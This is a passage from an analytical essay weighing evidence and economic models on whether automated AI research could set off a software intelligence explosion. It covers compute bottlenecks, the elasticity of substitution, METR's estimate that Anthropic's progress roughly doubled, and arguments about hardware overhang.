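A measure can also rise without limit while other abilities stay where they are. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If that time became infinite, it would mean only that the system was 100 percent reliable on tasks of that kind. METR's time horizon behaves similarly, so even an infinite horizon wouldn't show that a system was creative or learned quickly. Unlimited computing efficiency might not produce those abilities either, because much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose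 answers a computer can check, and progress could stall where no such check exists.

Chalmers states the argument without assuming a general scale of intelligence. It requires an ability such that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more, and it requires the abilities people care about to increase along with it. Programming is plausibly such a self-improving ability, and gains in it may well come with gains in mathematics. It is less clear that they would come with better judgment about which research direction to choose, which affects whether self-improvement continues.

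Ord regards the labor model as something like a lower bound, since automated researchers could work on intelligence instead of efficiency whenever that looked more useful. This is reasonable as long as a large human-level workforce could build more intelligent systems. None of the estimates of *r* measure how much research it would take to get from human-level systems to one far beyond the best humans, which is a different quantity from β.

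## Can the loop run on a fixed stock of chips?

The growth equation has research labor as its only input. But automated researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't add chips.

Suppose the owner of a human-level system has one cluster to spare for experiments, and the system generates 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training on the cluster, an hour to check whether it worked and another hour to check that nothing else got worse. Testing the ideas one after another takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. A system that generated ideas a hundred times as fast would finish its list sooner, but the tests would still take 1.4 years.

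Ten clusters would cut this to 50 days, but an owner with a fixed stock of chips has to make the tests smaller instead. If a test a hundredth of the size gives a useful result, the cluster can run 100 tests at a time and finish all 1,000 in five days. Testing the best 20 ideas at full size takes another ten days, so the whole search takes about two weeks.

The system could also choose better ideas to test. If it can rule out 900 of them just by thinking, full-size tests of the other 100 take 50 days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some situations AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work.

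But small tests can mislead, because some improvements help much more at large scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. Researchers who tested those changes on one very small model would have badly underestimated them. But researchers can also test an idea at several small sizes and extend the trend. Chan and colleagues note that this already works from very small scales in some cases, and that more research could improve it.

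### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the price of one input rises by 1 percent relative to the other, buyers who want the cheapest mix reduce their use of it relative to the other by σ percent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, buyers need the two in a fixed ratio whatever their prices.

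The usual formula for research output *F*, with labor *L* and experimental compute *E*, is

$$F = \left[aE^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Both inputs start at 1, and *a* is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^a × L^(1 − a). In the table, both inputs have equal weight, compute is fixed and the parallel penalty is left out.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
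|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise output past the limit in the last column. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses these limits to explain the objection, then replies to it. Economists' estimates of σ for labor and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI software progress at about six times its present speed.

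Such a cap would rule out some of the faster forecasts. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, but their calculation leaves out any shortage of compute. With equal weights and a σ of 0.67, progress could never speed up more than fourfold. It would also slow again after nearing that limit, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output stayed almost flat.

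### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that gets its research done. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more compute per employee. A company that can't will keep nearly the same mix. They therefore fitted the line

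$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of a unit of compute and the slope is σ.

They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. They estimated σ at −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

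Both answers come from the same price history. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. Buyers do this when two inputs are substitutes. But the compute needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of compute halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, one full-size experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if nothing else could replace experiments.

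Which result is more relevant depends on whether small tests are good enough. If they are, a company can divide its raw compute among as many of them as it likes. If ideas need tests near full size, better software doesn't let the company run more of them, because it also uses that software to train larger models, and the tests have to grow with the models.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation in the input they are meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

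The raw-compute estimate of σ is also less solid than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and their main estimate is above it. The practical difference is small, though, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 would still allow output to rise more than 300-fold.

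*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. Like *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, it favors running an experiment. An AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, using AI agents as the labor to save money. A cheaper option is to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

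### Why the limit may be weaker than it looks

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow along with labor even if the stock of chips is fixed.

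A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number stays fixed. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that researchers can make progress without a growing number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that they could make progress without more compute of any kind, because the compute available for smaller experiments grew rapidly throughout that period.

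Forethought also finds the low limits implausible because researchers with unlimited time to think could stop failing experiments early, design better ones and improve every layer of the code. It therefore dismisses any limit below 10 times the present speed and doubts limits below 30, which puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. These are judgments informed by conversations with AI researchers. Some of these gains would also run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double in speed.

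Another reason the industrial estimates are a poor guide is that they typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more able. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

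All of the limits in the table assume that compute and labor have equal weight, which nobody has established. If companies buy the cheapest mix of the two, the weights should match each one's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the limit at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 times to less than 8. With a weight of one third on compute, the limit would be 243 times.

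Forethought argues that a σ between 0.83 and 1 would make little difference in the early stages of an explosion. This is roughly true of how much research gets done, but less true of whether the loop keeps accelerating. At a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, the first doubling of labor raises output by 40 percent. Once labor has grown a hundredfold, another doubling adds only 21 percent. Progress would then keep speeding up only if the returns to software research, counted per doubling of labor and compute together, were above about 3.5, compared with 2 at the start. The loop could therefore stop accelerating long before research output came near its limit.

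The note concludes that there is a 10 to 40 percent chance that developers could raise effective training compute (computation multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A much smaller gain might be enough for a takeoff.

### Dividing past progress between people and chips

The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together in the past, but a rough calculation can estimate how much each contributed to progress. Suppose software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect. Suppose also that research compute grows fourfold a year, while the amount of work researchers do grows only 1.6-fold, after allowing for less able recruits and the parallel penalty.

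The missing number is how much researchers depend on chips. Suppose they would work 2.5 times as slowly with a tenth of the compute. If σ is 1, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4, since 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labor. The combined research input then grows at a yearly rate of

$$0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln 1.6 \approx 0.84$$

Software efficiency grows at a rate of ln 3.5, or about 1.25, so each doubling of the combined input brings about 1.5 doublings of efficiency. On fixed chips only the labor part can grow, which leaves

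$$0.6 \times \frac{1.25}{0.84} \approx 0.9$$

This is just below the threshold of 1, so progress would gradually slow. If researchers were responsible for all past progress, the same figures would give about 2.7, which is enough for an explosion.

Small changes in the assumptions move the result across the threshold. The result is 1.2 if researchers who lost 90% of their compute would work half as fast, and 0.7 if they would work a third as fast. The calculation also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the automated researchers' useful work. If it only doubled the number of copies, the parallel penalty would apply and the result would be lower.

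Growing hardware may also have contributed in a way that this calculation misses. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each improvement in algorithms helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. With fixed training compute, capabilities would then eventually stop rising no matter how good the algorithms became. Gundlach's results are consistent with this case. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for them, that developers found methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If their stock of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

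### More tasks and more work per chip

Companies may face a shortage of human labor as well as chips. In Tadepalli's model of this case, an explosion happens only if AI improves fast enough in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute).

The tasks are complements, with a baseline σ of 0.61 between them. If AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor would raise research output only about sixfold. At three quarters of the tasks, the limit would be about 35-fold. Being able to do more tasks raises this limit but doesn't add labor. If the chips do as much work as 1,000 researchers and the company employs 1,000 people, their joint output can't exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. Over time, research output is therefore limited by whichever improves more slowly, the range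 of tasks AI can do or the amount of labor the chips supply.

Tadepalli measures each as a return that, like *r*, has to be above 1. Pooled estimates suggest that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The return for efficiency is the ratio of these two growth rates, 1.07, so each doubling of research brings barely more than one doubling of efficiency.

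Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can do by how long they take people. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs a human. This is a generous reading of the evidence, since AI fails half the tasks at its horizon, and METR's tasks may not represent all of AI research.

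| | Baseline return | 95 percent interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85 percent |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56 percent |

The baseline for capability is above the median of 2.01 across the simulations. Both returns were above 1 in the 49 percent of simulations that produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of all simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely obstacle.

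Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The simulations draw on estimates of efficiency growth that range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

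The model leaves out experimental and training compute, but its efficiency gains come from a period when both were growing quickly. If compute has an exponent of 0.4, as in the rough calculation above, and grew fourfold a year, the efficiency return on fixed hardware falls from 1.07 to about 0.5. This adjustment is only as reliable as the guess it rests on, but it shows that 49 percent may be too high if experiments matter a great deal.

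The model could also be too pessimistic. It treats AI that is better than the best humans at a task as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about what to research. Such judgment would be especially valuable if the hardware is fixed. A system that could pick the 20 best ideas out of 1,000 without testing the rest would need only ten days on the cluster in the opening example.

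### Does training take too long?

Even if experiments need little compute, a developer still has to train each new base model. Chan and colleagues say this can currently take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

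A run can be too long because a developer who starts later can use better software. Suppose a model has to be ready on a certain date, the chips are fixed, and the developer can't change methods during the run. If software efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* gives the model an amount of effective computation proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. If software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, *g* is 1.25 and the best run length is 9.6 months, close to Epoch AI's figure. If *g* were ten times as large, the best length would be 29 days. Faster progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their runs, so three months is not a fixed minimum.

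On the same chips, a 29-day training run uses a tenth of the computation of a 9.6-month run, so software has to become ten times as efficient before the shorter run can produce an equally good model. That would take about ten weeks at the faster rate of progress, but almost two years at today's rate. Using efficiency gains to shorten runs, as Forethought proposes, should therefore work once progress is already fast, but it does little to help a loop that is only getting started.

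Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model, for example by training it further on particular skills. It is unclear how far such improvements can go, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. If improving an existing model can take it from human level to superintelligence, the time needed to train a new one hardly matters. If the developer needs even one new base model and still takes three months to train it, takeoff could happen over several months but not within days or weeks.

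## Is the loop already speeding up AI progress?

Most estimates of returns and bottlenecks come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI companies have since begun to report how much of this research their own models do. People cite these figures as evidence for three claims: that AI does much of the work, that AI progress is faster because of it, and that the acceleration can now sustain itself. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a company could hand most of its research tasks to AI and gain little speed if the remaining tasks took most of the time. The second doesn't imply the third either, because AI could double the pace of progress for a year before harder problems slowed it again.

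### How much of the research does AI do?

AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, Chan and colleagues report. The figure measures AI's share of the code rather than of the effort, since engineers still decide what to build and review the result. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

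Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues cite the figure without saying whether it counts tasks, hours or something else, which could make a large difference. Suppose AI completes 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people complete 74 tasks that each take eight hours. AI then does 26 percent of the tasks but only 4 percent of the work measured in hours.

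Even if the 26 percent refers to hours, it implies only a modest speedup by itself. If staff no longer spent any time on that work, they could finish the rest in 74 percent of the time, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, because some of what AI completes may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

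OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says it uses AI in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. These statements are about how many people use AI, which is weak evidence of how much research AI does.

AI can clearly do harder work than before. According to Anthropic figures reported in Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so the company's real training runs probably haven't sped up nearly as much.

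Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison that comes closer to measuring research judgment. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for 2025 Claude models. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

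Finding out whether progress is faster requires measuring progress rather than activity. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

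*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company, because fast progress appeals to investors but also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

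The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining models' scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores are too low, Anthropic's own trend probably exaggerates the acceleration.

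The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. Adding recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

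Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, suggests that Anthropic may have trained a larger model than the trend would predict. In that case, progress would slow again once its training compute returned to trend. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had access to internal data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress has doubled in speed and 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast.

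Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but not the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

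The doubling matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of a report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. It expressed less certainty in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

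All this is better evidence of acceleration than any company's count of code. But most of the public evidence for "twice as fast" comes from one benchmark index at one company, so it would be wrong to treat that figure as a measured constant.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

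Progress comes from better software and from growing training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the software. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. But researchers also need chips for experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the gain in software, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the increase in labor has to be larger still. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

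This means that each researcher works ten times as fast, which helps far more than giving each one nine extra colleagues would. The estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from their internal models.

The calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software has to improve 1.6 times as fast, and the same squaring gives a labor gain of about 2.6. METR's range for the pace of progress is therefore compatible with both AI that is very useful to researchers and AI that has transformed their work.

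Direct evidence on productivity varies just as widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that the value of their work had risen by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by a factor of 3. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. If coding contributes a third of a researcher's output, and code combines with other work at σ = 1, eight times the code exactly doubles the output. But agents may write less concise code, which would make the gain smaller.

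In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a gain of that size, Anthropic would be as happy to have no AI at all if each technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considers such a gain very unlikely. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The 12-fold figure deserves at least as much caution.

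### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A single large gain in productivity wouldn't keep progress accelerating. Suppose AI made total research effort ten times as large and then stopped improving. If each doubling of research doubles efficiency, software would eventually be ten times as efficient as it would have been otherwise. At a threefold gain a year, that is about two years of extra progress. Progress would be unusually fast until that tenfold gain was complete, and would then return to its old pace. The doubling METR found could be the start of such a temporary phase.

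For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to add enough research to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this as

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here *g_A* is the growth rate of software efficiency, and *g_R* is the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI labor. Their ratio is the return to research. The term *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one ECI unit more capable. The number 6.5 comes from the historical link between computation and ECI scores. A 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 units, so a full unit takes a gain of roughly 15 percent.

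The paper assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. The condition then holds if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit more than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic's progress would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

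Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 units, as Anthropic's staff reported, each unit raised it by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make 9 percent too high as well.

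It is also generous because the fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research effort also includes experiments, which a more capable model doesn't automatically supply. The next table shows how much each ECI unit would add for several estimates of the gain in labor. The last column gives labor half the weight in research, as Cotra does.

| Reported gain in labor productivity | Gain per ECI unit, if it applies to all research | If labor has half the weight |
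|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, low end of METR's survey | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 times, high end of METR's survey | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| 4 times, Anthropic's staff in April | 9 percent | 4 percent |
| 12 times, Anthropic's staff in November | 17 percent | 8 percent |

Only one of the eight figures is above 15 percent. That figure is too high because the staff who reported a 12-fold gain were using models more advanced than Opus 4.8, so the gain accumulated over more than 16 units.

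However, these are averages since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per unit than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain in labor really tripled between April and November, it exceeded 15 percent per unit as long as the models advanced by fewer than about eight units. If labor is given half weight, the limit is about four units. Two informal surveys can't establish a tripling, but they show how a loop that is too weak on average could already be strong enough with the latest models.

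The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. If research effort had instead grown fivefold a year while software efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 percent. Faster growth in effort is plausible for 2026, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

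So the calibration is weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. This fits Chan and colleagues' view that productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. The calibration is more useful for showing which numbers matter. About half the runs in Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion, so they don't settle the question either.

### Narrow and broad gains

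METR's assessment and the ECI both mostly concern tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at AI research and similar work, such as mathematics and coding, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

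Broad abilities improve faster only if better algorithms keep adding to them. If software efficiency grew 20 percent faster, but each gain in efficiency added 30 percent less broad ability than before, broad progress would slow to 84 percent of its old pace. This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that is slow to collect, such as results from biology experiments.

Even the narrow loop could stall after an initial speedup if AI helps with only some parts of AI research. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises the total only to 1.98. Further gains then depend on improving the other process. AI will probably speed up work that takes few resources to check, such as making a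 finished model run faster, before it speeds up the search for new model designs.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still spread if, for example, a system built to do well on research benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. If it never spread, it would not lead to superintelligence, so it would not count as a takeoff.

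### Two readings of the same evidence

Ramez Naam, the technology writer who compared token use with experiments at OpenAI, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. The gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is much smaller, less than a factor of two (15 percent against 9 percent). But if the calibration used the productivity gains in METR's survey instead of the fourfold figure, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

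Naam accepts that AI already outperforms people in some narrow fields and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Naam's objection is that large increases in AI activity improve results only slightly. Steady progress has required exponentially more resources, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. If so, a company could automate more of its research every month without making faster progress, and figures such as Anthropic's 26 percent would not be evidence of an explosion.

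The essay, published in September before METR's assessment, argued in part that there was no sign of acceleration. That argument is now weaker, though the estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives it some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has since added evidence about real work by comparing the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that benchmark trends imply. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark lengths are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Where the benchmarks imply a month of work (160 hours), the internal data imply four or five hours.

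A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days, so if task lengths at OpenAI grew at the same rate, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years. Naam reports that those task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, which would weaken the fast-takeoff argument much more than a fixed delay would.

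Cotra reads the evidence the opposite way, arguing that AI has already sped up researchers several-fold and that their work produces better AI, which will speed them up further. If a month now yields as much research as a year once did, the same amount may soon take much less than a month. A naive extrapolation of this acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

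Cotra's case has an advantage over most earlier arguments for a fast takeoff because it starts from a measured change in the pace of progress. But one year of faster progress is too short a record to show whether the pace will keep rising or the jump will fade. The automation figures don't show this either. Anthropic's share rose 26-fold in five months, and at that rate it would have passed 100 percent in October. Its growth therefore has to slow, but two data points aren't enough to show at what level.

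### Measurements that would tell them apart

The simplest test is to keep measuring the pace of progress. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's rate should rise well above twice its old rate during 2027, without training compute growing faster to match. If the gain was temporary, the rate should fall back even as AI takes over more of the work. For a fair comparison, companies would have to disclose the scores and training compute of their internal models as well as their released ones.

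A trial could measure more directly how much a better model adds to research. METR (2026) has found it hard to run trials that compare work with and without AI, because developers hold back tasks they would hate to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out makes the gain look too small. But the formula needs only the difference between one model and the next, so a company could randomly assign its teams to an older or a newer model, and nobody would have to give up AI. If the models were five ECI units apart, the threshold of 15 percent per unit would compound to a doubling of productivity, which is much easier to detect than a 15 percent difference.

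Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and how fast their algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list these among the biggest unknowns, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them. With those figures, economists could measure the return instead of assuming it is 1. Chan and colleagues also suggest reporting the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. This would be more informative than the share of code AI writes, if companies agreed on what counts as a contribution.

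Companies would have to test each new model on the same open-ended projects, with people judging the finished work, to tell a narrow acceleration from a broad one. OpenAI's and Google's internal task lengths are a first step toward this. If those lengths begin to double as quickly as the benchmark horizons do, Naam's main evidence against a fast takeoff will be much weaker.

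## Would a later arrival find more spare hardware?

The number of copies of the first human-level system that can run at once depends partly on why nobody built it sooner. If its developers knew how to build it and were only waiting for enough computing power, they will have little left over for extra copies when it works. If they already had plenty of computing power but lacked a key idea, they could run many copies as soon as they had it.

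Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used this distinction to question a popular forecast of human-level AI before 2060. Solomonoff, Moravec and others had argued that computing power beyond the human brain's would become cheap within several decades, and they expected the software to follow within about two more.

The step from hardware to software is the doubtful one. In the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that progress in AI was limited by the need for rare insights and for experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

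If hardware is the last obstacle, Sandberg expects the first system to run on something like the largest supercomputer of its day, close to the limit of what its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies, so the supply of new hardware limits how fast the intelligence explosion can go. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough for a human-level system. This creates a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a large quantity of hardware that owners can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. An early arrival should therefore lead to a gradual takeoff, and a late arrival to a sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

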